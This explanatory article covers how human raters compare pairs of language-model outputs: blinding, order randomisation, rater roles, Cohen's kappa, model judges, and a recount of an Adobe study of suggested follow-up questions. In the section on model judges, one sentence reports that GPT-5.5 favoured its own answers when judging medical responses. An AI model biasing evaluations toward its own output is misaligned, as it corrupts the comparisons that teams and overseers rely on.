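# How raters' professional roles and subjective criteria shape human comparisons of language-model outputs

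## How people compare two model outputs

Companies build chatbots, search tools and assistants on language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. Whenever a team changes a model or its instructions, it has to find out whether the new version is better than the old one. A program can check the answer to a sum, but checking a summary, a suggested question or a paragraph of advice is much harder because many different answers would be acceptable. So teams show people two outputs for the same input and ask which is better. Researchers call this a pairwise comparison and the person who judges a rater (or, in some papers, an annotator).

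The result of a comparison depends on the two systems, who the raters are, which quality the team asks them to compare, and which answers the form allows. In a 2024 study at Adobe by Shen, Lee and colleagues, *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, raters in engineering and product jobs gave different answers about the same two systems.

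Raters could instead score each output on its own, but scores are too coarse to capture some preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human judgments of model responses, includes pairs in which both responses had the same helpfulness score. In 45.5% of those pairs, raters still consistently preferred one response.

### One comparison, step by step

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026), for example, Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 practising US physicians compare answers from four systems: the specialised medical tool OpenEvidence and the general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

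One input is a question about which laboratory tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. Software picks two of the four systems at random and shows their answers side by side as Answer A and Answer B, in identical formatting and without company names. The physician reads both answers and compares them on a criterion, which is a quality with a written definition. The first criterion, "clinical utility", is defined as which response is more useful for providing high-quality care. The physician picks one of five options, from "A is much better" through "About equal" to "B is much better", and then does the same for accuracy, source quality, verifiability and completeness. If the physician picks "A is somewhat better" for clinical utility, the software records a win on that criterion for the system that supplied Answer A.

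A judgment is decisive if the rater picks a winner. Any other answer, such as "About equal", is a tie, and it is often unclear what a rater means by one. Ties are common. When the physicians compared Gemini and Claude on accuracy, they preferred Gemini 28.5% of the time and Claude 26.4% of the time, so about 45% of those comparisons were ties.

Most product teams compare just two systems, a new one and a baseline, which is the existing or simpler system that the new one has to beat. In a small exploratory study in *CounselPlex* (2026), five people each compared the same 20 pairs of spoken counselling responses. They preferred the new system in 52 of the 100 judgments and the baseline in 33, and chose a tie in the other 15. The new system's win rate is 61.2% when ties are excluded (52 out of 85). When ties are included, its net preference is 19 points, the share of judgments it won minus the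 share the baseline won. One rater never chose a tie, while another chose it for six of the 20 pairs.

The physicians favoured OpenEvidence on all five criteria, with net preferences between 25 and 39 points. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, though it followed a plan agreed with the outside researchers. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues also point to a rival study in which 12 physicians scored answers to ChatGPT users' questions one at a time and rated general tools above specialised ones. The two studies used different raters, questions and scoring methods, so it is not yet clear which difference reversed the result.

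### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Teams hide the source of each output because knowing it can change raters' judgments. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given literary style. People picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The passages were the same throughout, so the labels alone caused the difference of almost 14 percentage points between the correct and swapped conditions.

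Labels do not always have this effect. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 254 people each read one very short story. Telling them that an AI had written it did not change their average ratings, though they assumed that stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write. People in the Queneau experiment saw two labels at once, which may make a label harder to ignore. Hiding the source takes little effort, so a team can do it without first settling whether labels would affect its raters.

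Raters may still recognise a system after its name is removed. Feng and colleagues based their main analysis on answers without citations, because the way a system cites sources can identify it. About half of their physicians also had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

The order of the two responses also matters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters leaned towards the second response by 5.1 points. Perhaps they remembered the last response best, or perhaps stronger models had written more of the second responses. Randomizing the order separately for each pair rules out the second explanation. Raters may still favour the response on the right, but randomizing spreads that bias over both systems, so neither benefits in the long run. Correcting for order afterwards takes more work. For *Crashing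 Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of workers' ratings of AI output on job tasks, researchers had to estimate the effect of position and subtract it from ratings they had collected without randomizing the order.

### Role, expertise and demographic group

A role is the job a rater does or stands in for, such as engineer or marketer. Expertise is what the rater knows. A demographic group is a category such as age or gender. The three often overlap and are easy to confuse. Two engineers share a role even if one has used the product for five years and the other for a week. An engineer who moves into marketing changes role but keeps the expertise. Expertise mostly helps a rater notice wrong answers, while a role shapes what the rater needs the answer for.

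Every rater in the physicians' study was a doctor, and each judged questions from their own specialty. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less suited to measuring clinical utility. It also cannot show what nurses or patients would prefer.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators. Gender, race, age and political orientation affect judgments on socially charged tasks such as spotting toxic language, but they do not consistently explain differences in answers on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. Individuals also differ in stable ways; agreeable people, for instance, tend to be lenient. Xu and Jurgens therefore warn against inferring one person's answers from a group's average. Their evidence concerns demographic groups, but the warning applies equally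 to inferring what engineers think from the answers of two engineers.

### Agreement and kappa

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item. Here are two invented raters who judged the same ten pairs on one criterion.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New better | New better | Yes |
| 2 | New better | Tie | No |
| 3 | Baseline better | Baseline better | Yes |
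| 4 | New better | New better | Yes |
| 5 | Tie | Tie | Yes |
| 6 | New better | New better | Yes |
| 7 | Baseline better | Tie | No |
| 8 | New better | New better | Yes |
| 9 | Tie | Baseline better | No |
| 10 | New better | New better | Yes |

They gave the same answer on seven items out of ten, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Luck would have produced some of that. Rater 1 answered "new better" six times, "baseline better" twice and "tie" twice. Rater 2 gave those answers five, two and three times. Had each of them scattered the same answers over the items at random, the expected agreement would be:

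- both "new better": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- both "baseline better": 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- both "tie": 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

That adds up to 0.40. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Many papers use labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, under which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These cut-offs are only a convention. For comparison, experts who judged suggested interface improvements for *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reached an average kappa of 0.724.

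Kappa can be very low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two raters each say "new better" on nine items and "tie" on one, but choose different items for the tie. They agree on eight items out of ten, but chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. Raw agreement can also make raters look more consistent than they are. Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77%, counting two physicians as agreeing if their answers were within one step of each other on the five-option scale. Two people choosing at random would agree by that definition 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, but on the Landis and Koch scale they are fair at best.

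Whenever the raters in the table above disagree, one has picked a winner and the other has called a tie. Similarly, people who compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same answer only 44% of the time, but directly contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

### Why careful raters still disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Raters who cannot reproduce their own answers will not consistently match other raters' answers. Setting a minimum time per rating filters out the most careless ones. Feng and colleagues discarded 18 ratings that physicians had finished in under ten seconds.

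In other cases, raters disagree because the question is poorly defined. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently when they defined them at all. Raters then supply their own definitions. If one takes "useful" to mean "I would click on this" and another takes it to mean "this is correct and on topic", they can disagree even when both are careful. Hiring experts does not necessarily help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of people and models sorting texts by written rules, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models also agreed about, but 60% of the time on texts that the models disagreed about.

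Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, and rewording the instructions won't make a person who likes short answers prefer long ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, where many answers can be good. Raters often split, on some pairs almost evenly across all the options.

Inconsistent raters, an unclear question and real differences between users can all produce the same kappa, so a team cannot tell from kappa alone whether to replace its raters, rewrite its question or accept that it has two kinds of user. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice exposes inconsistency. Asking for a written reason with each answer, as in *CounselPlex*, can show that two raters were judging different qualities.

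High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their judgments are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability, which random error reduces, from validity, which systematic error reduces. Ten raters who all misread a criterion in the same way can agree perfectly and still judge the wrong thing.

### Why ask people when models can judge

A language model can fill in the same form in seconds for very little money. Using a model as the judge may be enough when each decision has a checkable answer. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions about whether an AI agent had done what its task required, with a kappa of about 0.90.

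People are also no more consistent with one another than models are. When human raters judged the research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, they agreed with one another 44% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human raters 64% to 65% of the time, though the margins of error overlap with those of the human figure. The two models agreed with each other 82% of the time.

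The better reason for asking people is that on many criteria their choice is what the team wants to measure. If the team wants to know which suggestion an engineer would click, a model can only predict the engineer's choice, and several models can make the same mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges, some of them fairly old, with three human raters per item on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as the people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement among the people. On a criterion with verifiable requirements, it was 88% as high. Adding more models does not fix this if they all share the same bias.

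Newer model judges had similar trouble with the medical answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 generally picked the same best system as the physicians, but they ranked the others differently and reported larger margins. GPT-5.5 also notably favored its own answers. With only four systems, a single swap greatly changes how closely the rankings match, but a team relying on these judges to choose between the second and third best would have chosen wrong.

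Predicting how satisfied a particular person will be seems harder still. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of a research assistant that tailors its reports to the reader. Model judges predicted those users' satisfaction ratings no better than always guessing the most common rating would. The interviews also revealed nine kinds of flaw that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated what the user knew.

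People are not always better judges than models, though. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert checked labels without knowing whether a person or a model had assigned them. In one category, where people and models seldom agreed, the expert endorsed 65% of the models' labels and 23% of the people's.

Many teams will want both human and model ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a model rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item where the model predicts people's ratings poorly. Statistical corrections like this need a human answer as their target. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that people agree, or that a fixed rule has settled their disagreements. Where people differ systematically, the target may have to be the whole spread of human answers,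 which a team can only learn by asking the people concerned.

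## The Adobe study: engineers and product staff rate suggested questions

Companies use Adobe Experience Platform to combine their data about each customer into a single profile, then decide whom to target with which campaign. The platform is large and fairly technical, so Adobe built an assistant that answers questions about it in a chat panel. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe the assistant's users as marketers with different jobs and levels of technical skill. The assistant explains how the platform works, using Adobe's public documentation, and looks up facts about a company's own data. Adobe made it generally available in June 2024.

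An empty chat box gives new users little idea of what to type, so the assistant lists a few clickable follow-up questions under every answer. Adobe's *AI Assistant UI Guide (Legacy)* calls these "related suggestions". Adobe has since released a newer assistant that also carries out multi-step tasks.

To improve these suggestions, Shen and colleagues first sorted users' real questions by how each related to the one before. Users had moved to an unrelated topic in 36% of cases and to a related one in 30%. Only 11% of the questions followed up on the assistant's answer, and the remaining 23% fit none of these groups. Suggestions that only continue from the last answer would therefore miss most of what users ask next.

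### One model, two prompts

The team sampled 250 interactions between users and the assistant for the evaluation. The baseline and the new system both used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to generate suggestions, and both retrieved Adobe documents in the same way. They differed in the prompt, the written instructions given to the model.

The new system used a separate prompt for suggestions. The team added the assistant's latest answer, the user's earlier questions, and a set of question categories for the model to fill. For example, an "expansion" question introduces a related concept, while a "follow-up" question concerns the next step after the answer. The team also instructed the model to write as a specialist in the platform and to keep each question between 8 and 15 words. Because the answer, the history and the categories were added together, the study cannot show which of them made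 a difference.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the new system with a user who asks, "How is profile richness calculated?" Profile richness is roughly the amount of data a company stores per customer. Adobe's product description for *Real-Time Customer Data Platform (B2C Edition)* (2026) defines the average as all the production data in the profile store divided by the number of profiles the company has licensed, and caps it at 75 kilobytes. A company licensed for a million profiles could thus store 75 gigabytes. After answering, the assistant suggests two questions:

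- "What are the implications of exceeding the Profile Richness entitlement?" (expansion)
- "What are the steps to monitor and manage Profile Richness effectively?" (follow-up)

Someone who only wanted the formula might click neither suggestion. But a user who did not know that the contract sets a limit could learn this just by reading the first one. The pair can therefore rate poorly on usefulness but well on discoverability.

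### What the raters did

Ten people who knew the platform compared pairs of suggestions like these with the baseline's. The team briefed them beforehand, hid which system had produced each set, and shuffled the order.

Shen and colleagues publish a screenshot of the rating form in which a user has asked how to find the ID of a sandbox, a separate workspace within the platform. The rater sees this question and the assistant's answer, and can open as many as five of the user's earlier questions. The form shows two sets of suggested questions side by side. One includes a question about additional steps for retrieving the ID. The other has questions about how to view a sandbox's details and roles, and what types of sandbox exist.

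The rater first marks whether the assistant's answer was relevant, then compares the two sets on five criteria:

- relatedness: whether the suggestions are relevant to the user's question and the assistant's answer
- validity: whether they are proper questions about the platform and, if the rater can tell, answerable
- usefulness: how likely someone is to pick at least one of them as the next question
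- diversity: whether they differ from one another and cover a range of topics
- discoverability: whether they help the user find new features, capabilities or information

For each criterion, raters can choose the first set, the second set, "equally good", or an option for when neither set satisfies the criterion. Shen and colleagues label this last option "both bad" in their results. Raters can also leave comments at the end.

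Shen and colleagues took the criteria of relatedness, validity and usefulness from *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models for Personalized Contextual Query Suggestion* (Baek, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), a study of suggested queries for a web search engine. They added diversity because users want different things, and discoverability because helping people explore the platform was a main aim of the project.

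None of the five criteria required raters to click a suggestion and see the assistant's answer, so they could prefer a question for its usefulness even if the assistant would have answered it badly. For a later Adobe assistant for visitors to its annual conference, however, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) kept a follow-up question only if the system could answer it accurately and with high confidence (*Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*).

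### The pooled results

The new system won more judgments than the baseline on every criterion. The last column of the table gives its net preference in percentage points.

| Criterion | New better | Baseline better | Equally good | Both bad | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 29.7% | 21.5% | 46.4% | 2.2% | +8.2 |
| Validity | 16.7% | 13.4% | 68.5% | 0.9% | +3.3 |
| Usefulness | 35.4% | 27.8% | 35.1% | 1.5% | +7.6 |
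| Diversity | 19.7% | 17.1% | 62.0% | 0.9% | +2.6 |
| Discoverability | 33.4% | 23.2% | 40.1% | 3.0% | +10.2 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise usefulness and discoverability, where the gaps were among the largest, but even there the new system won only about a third of the judgments. They report neither margins of error nor the number of judgments behind the percentages, so readers cannot calculate the margins themselves.

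### Four raters, two roles

Shen and colleagues then split the results by role. They chose engineers and product staff to represent two typical kinds of platform user. An engineer might manage and model customer data, while someone in a product role might set up and trigger personalised campaigns. The researchers publish individual results for two engineers (E1 and E2) and two product raters (P1 and P2), whose answers on usefulness and discoverability were as follows.

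| Rater | Criterion | New better | Baseline better | Equally good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Usefulness | 43.3% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| E2 | Usefulness | 40.6% | 50.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| P1 | Usefulness | 56.9% | 22.5% | 20.6% | 0% |
| P2 | Usefulness | 15.7% | 15.7% | 67.2% | 1.5% |
| E1 | Discoverability | 61.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| E2 | Discoverability | 37.5% | 34.4% | 25.0% | 0% |
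| P1 | Discoverability | 55.9% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 0% |
| P2 | Discoverability | 17.2% | 12.7% | 67.9% | 2.2% |

According to Shen and colleagues, P1 strongly preferred the new system, and P2 slightly favoured it on everything except diversity. They take this as a sign that the new suggestions suit product-focused users, who care about relevance and utility. E2 preferred the baseline on usefulness, "possibly" because engineers want immediate technical relevance and precision, though the engineers did see improvements in diversity and discoverability. Shen and colleagues conclude that people in different roles understand "useful" and "discoverable" differently even when given the same definitions, and that suggestions should be tailored to users' roles.

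### Recovering the counts

A percentage based on 30 judgments is much less reliable than one based on 300. Shen and colleagues do not report the counts, but readers can infer them from the rounded proportions.

Take P2. On diversity, P2's share of "both bad" answers is 0.007. If that was a single answer, P2 made between 134 and 153 comparisons, because 1/133 rounds to 0.008 and 1/154 to 0.006. (Two answers would require at least 267 comparisons, more than the 250 interactions in the sample.) P2's other proportions rule out every number in that range except 134. On usefulness, for instance:

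- equally good: 90/134 = 0.6716, published as 0.672
- new better: 21/134 = 0.1567, published as 0.157
- baseline better: 21/134 = 0.1567, published as 0.157
- both bad: 2/134 = 0.0149, published as 0.015

The four counts add up to 134. For E1, E2 and P1, the smallest totals that fit are 60, 32 and 102. Twice any of these totals would also fit, but only if all of that rater's counts were even, which is very unlikely. All of these figures are inferred from rounding, and Adobe has not published them.

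Each cell below gives the number of judgments for new better / baseline better / equally good / both bad.

| Criterion | E1 (60) | E2 (32) | P1 (102) | P2 (134) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 14 / 11 / 31 / 4 | 9 / 10 / 12 / 0 | 59 / 22 / 21 / 0 | 21 / 16 / 94 / 3 |
| Validity | 4 / 6 / 48 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 24 / 0 | 31 / 11 / 60 / 0 | 20 / 17 / 95 / 2 |
| Usefulness | 26 / 24 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 16 / 2 / 0 | 58 / 23 / 21 / 0 | 21 / 21 / 90 / 2 |
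| Diversity | 19 / 11 / 29 / 1 | 13 / 8 / 9 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 81 / 0 | 15 / 18 / 100 / 1 |
| Discoverability | 37 / 15 / 8 / 0 | 12 / 11 / 8 / 0 | 57 / 22 / 23 / 0 | 23 / 17 / 91 / 3 |

E2's answers total 31 instead of 32 on every criterion, and E1's total 59 on validity, presumably because E2 left one comparison blank and E1 left one answer blank.

### Where the text and the numbers part

The published interpretation is correct that P1 strongly preferred the new system, by more than two to one on relatedness, usefulness and discoverability. But P2 chose each system 21 times on usefulness, so the published claim that P2 slightly favoured the new system is wrong.

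There is little evidence for the account of engineers. E2 preferred the baseline on usefulness by 16 judgments to 13, a result that would have reversed if two judgments had changed. E1, the other engineer, leaned towards the new system by 26 to 24, which Shen and colleagues do not discuss. They report improved discoverability for both engineers, but while the difference is clear for E1 (37 to 15), it is only one judgment for E2 (12 to 11). They also offer no evidence for why E2 preferred the baseline, and they report no comments from the comment box, which might have held some.

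The same arithmetic works on the pooled results from all ten raters. The four published raters made 328 comparisons, so the total must be higher. The smallest total that reproduces all 20 pooled proportions is 461. Some larger totals also fit, including 539, because proportions rounded to three decimal places distinguish less well between large totals. The total is very probably 461, though, because it also implies one blank answer on each criterion except validity, which has two, and these match the blanks that E1 and E2 left.

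If so, P1 and P2 made just over half of all the judgments, and P1 alone accounts for the new system's lead on usefulness. Across all ten raters, the new system won 163 judgments on that criterion and the baseline won 128. Without P1, they would tie at 105 each. On discoverability, the new system's lead would shrink to 97 to 85 without P1.

The other six raters made only 133 comparisons between them, about 22 each. Subtracting the four published raters from the totals gives the six raters' combined answers:

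| Criterion | New better | Baseline better | Equally good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 34 | 40 | 56 | 3 |
| Validity | 18 | 25 | 89 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 45 | 44 | 41 | 3 |
| Diversity | 32 | 33 | 67 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 25 | 42 | 55 | 11 |

Shen and colleagues say they show only four raters to save space, and that these four capture the main trends and variations in the whole group. Subtracting their counts from the totals suggests otherwise. On discoverability, the criterion in the paper's title, the six raters not shown preferred the baseline by 42 to 25, and would still have preferred it by 60 to 51 if the true total were 539. Shen and colleagues do not say which of the six were engineers and which were in product roles, so readers cannot tell whether this pattern is related to role.

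### Colleagues in place of customers

The raters were probably Adobe employees, since the rating form opens with "Dear colleague" and includes an instruction to imagine using the platform. Choosing them was reasonable because the team needed people who know the product, but an Adobe product manager does a different job from a marketer at a company that buys it. P1 and P2 stand in for marketers, and the study has no marketers' answers to compare with theirs.

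Staff may be especially poor stand-ins for customers when rating discoverability, because someone who helped build a feature has to guess whether a customer would know about it. The raters also had little context, since they saw the user's recent questions but not the user's job. Shen and colleagues do not say whether engineers judged only engineers' questions or any that came up.

Baek and colleagues had a similar problem with their search engine and acknowledge that the person judging a personalised suggestion is rarely the person it was meant for. They gave each rater the 30 most frequent topics in the user's search history and a summary of what the user seemed to know and care about. This at least gave raters a shared picture of the user, though they were still judging on someone else's behalf.

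Maharaj and colleagues faced a version of this problem while checking the Adobe assistant's answers for errors. They wanted to separate errors a user would notice from errors that look like correct answers, and had to ask whether "the user" was an expert or a novice. They broke the judgment into narrower questions and had experts settle disagreements. That works for errors because there is usually a fact to check, but if two people would click on different suggestions, an expert cannot say which person is wrong.

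Raters judging a suggestion's usefulness are predicting how it will be received, which Adobe can observe from whether customers click it. Shen and colleagues list click-through rates and feature exploration as measures for future work.

### No agreement figure

Shen and colleagues do not report how often their raters agreed, or how many interactions more than one person judged. If all the comparisons came from the 250 sampled interactions, the four published raters' 328 comparisons must include at least 78 repeats. So Adobe probably has the data to calculate agreement, though the repeats may be spread thinly over many pairs of raters.

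The overlap also affects the comparison between roles. E2 judged at most 32 interactions and P1 judged 102. If these were mostly different interactions, E2 may have preferred the baseline more often just because it did better on the ones E2 saw. Comparing their answers on shared interactions would rule out that explanation.

Baek and colleagues had two people rate about 27% of their data. On usefulness, those raters gave the same score 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Adobe's study took its criterion from this work, but the agreement figure does not carry over because the raters and the task were different. Baek and colleagues hired 12 raters in India through an outside company and had them score each suggestion on a three-point scale, on behalf of a user described to them. Adobe's raters compared two sets of suggestions and were not given a user description.

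Gaps like these are common. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often omitted agreement values, especially when the task was to evaluate a model's output. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found that only around half of the papers they analysed included the guidelines given to raters or justified the qualities being judged. Shen and colleagues did better than most in some respects. They did both of these things and also published individual raters' results, which were needed to recover the counts.

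## Defining usefulness, discoverability and other criteria

Shen and colleagues define usefulness in their appendix as how likely "a user" would be to choose at least one of the suggestions next. However, the question on the rating form for Adobe's raters began "How likely are you to select". The raters were therefore estimating their own choice rather than a user's, and this difference matters most when a team wants to compare roles.

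### "A user" or "you"

An engineer and a marketer might compare two sets of suggestions for someone who has just learned how to find a sandbox's ID. The engineer might prefer the set that includes a question about copying a data model into the sandbox, while the marketer might prefer the set that includes one about testing a campaign there.

If the two raters are asked what a user would select, both are estimating what users of the platform generally do. Their jobs can still affect their answers, since an engineer may mostly know other engineers. But when they disagree, at most one of them is right, and click records could show which. If they are asked what "you" would select, both can be right. Each rater's job is then part of what is being measured, and a disagreement suggests that people in the two roles want different things.

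Adobe's form did not make clear whose point of view raters should take. Raters were told to imagine using the platform, then answered questions addressed to "you". They could answer as Adobe employees, as typical users, or as the particular person whose conversation they were reading. An engineer judging a marketer's question might answer differently from each point of view. Shen and colleagues briefed the raters beforehand, which may have resolved the ambiguity, but they do not report what they said.

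The wording also weakens one of their conclusions. They think the split between raters suggests that people in different roles perceive "useful" differently even when they share a definition. But raters who understood "How likely are you to select" in exactly the same way could have produced the same results, because they would select different things.

A first-person question works best when the raters belong to the group whose preferences the team wants to know. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language technology researchers to compare passages from papers in their own field, using statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently". When raters stand in for other people, the team needs to ask in the third person and specify who those people are. For example, "a user" of Adobe's platform might be an engineer or a marketer,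 a novice or an expert. Raters who picture different users will disagree even if each is right about the user they have in mind.

### Three wordings of discoverability

Shen and colleagues take the term "discoverability" from the design researcher Don Norman, who uses it for how well people can tell what a system lets them do and "where and how" to do it. They add that people often fail to notice new or updated functions as systems become more complex, citing a 2024 article by Mackamul, Casiez and Malacria, *Clarifying and differentiating discoverability*. Earlier researchers addressed this problem in desktop software by suggesting relevant commands a person had not yet used.

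In the Adobe study, this idea became three slightly different criteria:

- in the appendix, whether the suggestions help "the user" discover new features, capabilities or information
- in the form's instructions, whether they "encourage the user to better explore" what the platform can do
- in the form's question, whether they "help you discover new features, capabilities, or information"

A suggestion can encourage exploration without revealing anything. "What else can I do with sandboxes?" might prompt a user to explore, but it names no feature. The definition of discoverability in the instructions also closely resembles the new system's prompt, in which the team told the model to help the user "better explore AEP and its capabilities" (AEP is the platform). Raters who used that definition were partly checking whether the model had followed its prompt, which is useful to know but does not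 show that users would discover anything.

The word "information" makes the criterion much broader than Norman's idea, because almost any sensible question about the platform leads to information that somebody lacks. But all three versions leave out Norman's "where and how", so a suggestion that only names a feature counts as much as one that leads to instructions for using it.

The version with "you" fits the raters worst, because the team had recruited people who already knew the platform. If they had answered it literally, they would often have said that neither set showed them anything new. But they chose "both bad" in only 3% of discoverability judgments, so most of them were probably judging on someone else's behalf. They would then have had to set aside their own knowledge, as staff must when guessing what customers know. Psychologists call the difficulty of doing this the curse of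 knowledge.

### How usefulness parted from relevance

Search engines had a similar problem before chat assistants did. Bing's developers used to judge the "People Also Ask" questions shown alongside its search results by relevance, meaning whether they were on topic. *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions* (Rosset, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that this stopped working as the systems improved, because nearly all the questions scored well on relevance and users did not always prefer the more relevant ones. For example, someone who searches for "transformer architecture", a design for neural networks, probably knows what deep learning is, so "What is Deep Learning?" is relevant but unhelpful.

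They therefore defined a useful suggestion as one that leads to something of value to the user, such as needed information, the next step in a task, or a better way into a topic. They also named five ways a suggestion can fail. About 25 professional judges labelled some 2,800 pairs of queries and suggestions, with at least five judges on each pair. For the pairs where the majority chose a given label, the last column below gives the share of individual labels that agreed.

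| Label | Search query | Suggested question | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | best hair clippers | What clippers do barbers use? | 70% |
| Misses the intent | play Netflix movies on TV | How to play DVD videos on TV? | 77% |
| Too specific | book cheap flights | What are some cheap airlines which fly to London? | 62% |
| Prequel (the user probably knew it) | verizon yahoo purchase | Who bought out Yahoo? | 59% |
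| Repeats the query | heartburn remedies | What is good for heartburn relief? | 75% |
| Repeats the answer | jaundice in newborns | How to tell if your newborn has jaundice? | 50% |

The "prequel" label most closely resembles Adobe's discoverability, since judges had to decide what a stranger already knew. They agreed on it less than on whether a suggestion missed the intent or repeated the query. This comparison is rough, because only 103 pairs had "prequel" as the majority label, and the label with the lowest match, "repeats the answer", requires no guess about anyone's knowledge. Even with full-time judges, written guidelines and worked examples, the overall kappa was only 0.36. Those judges could draw on their own experience as ordinary web users, while an Adobe engineer has no similar experience to draw on when judging what a new customer finds unfamiliar.

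Adobe's "usefulness" also differs from the quality that Rosset and colleagues defined under the same name. Adobe's raters judged how likely someone was to pick a suggestion. A suggestion that rephrases the user's question more neatly might be picked, and so count as useful at Adobe, but Bing's judges had to mark it as a failure. A team that borrows a criterion from earlier work should therefore borrow its full definition along with its name.

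### Which criteria divide raters

Raters disagree more about some criteria than others, and usefulness is often among the criteria they disagree about most. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) had experts and ordinary users score seven language models' answers to requests in Russian, mostly on a scale of 0, 1 or 2, with a written reason for each score. They report an agreement score for each of the 66 criteria, with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.88. "Absence of excessive repetitions" reached 0.98, while usefulness (0.73) and general impression (0.71) had the lowest agreement.

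Martynov and colleagues had expected this and assigned five raters to those two criteria, compared with two or three for most others, which makes the scores harder to compare. Agreement on repetitions may also be high because the models rarely repeated themselves, so most answers received the same score. But easy cases cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary users also agreed well (0.94) on whether an answer was easy to understand, another criterion the researchers class as subjective.

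Comparisons show a similar pattern. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues paid 420 online workers to compare answers to search questions. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half, all from the same retrieved documents. Five workers judged each pair on seven criteria, each worded as a short question beginning "Which response". The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, first for all the workers and then with the least reliable workers, roughly a quarter, removed.

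| "Which response ..." | All workers | Without the least reliable |
|---|---|---|
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| explains things more in detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 |

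Workers agreed most on the two criteria for which they could point to something in the text, such as an extra topic or a longer explanation. Removing the least reliable workers raised agreement on every criterion and narrowed the gaps between criteria, so some of the original difference came from the workers rather than the criteria's wording. But part of the rise comes from the filtering method, which estimates reliability largely from how well each worker's answers fit with everyone else's. If a quarter of the workers had wanted something different from an answer, the filter could have removed them, which makes it risky to use in a study of roles.

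Gienapp and colleagues also left out clarity criteria, because clarity depends on what the user needs and nobody had described the users' needs. Usefulness and discoverability depend on the user at least as much, so a team is not ready to collect ratings on either until it can say who the user is and what that person is trying to do.

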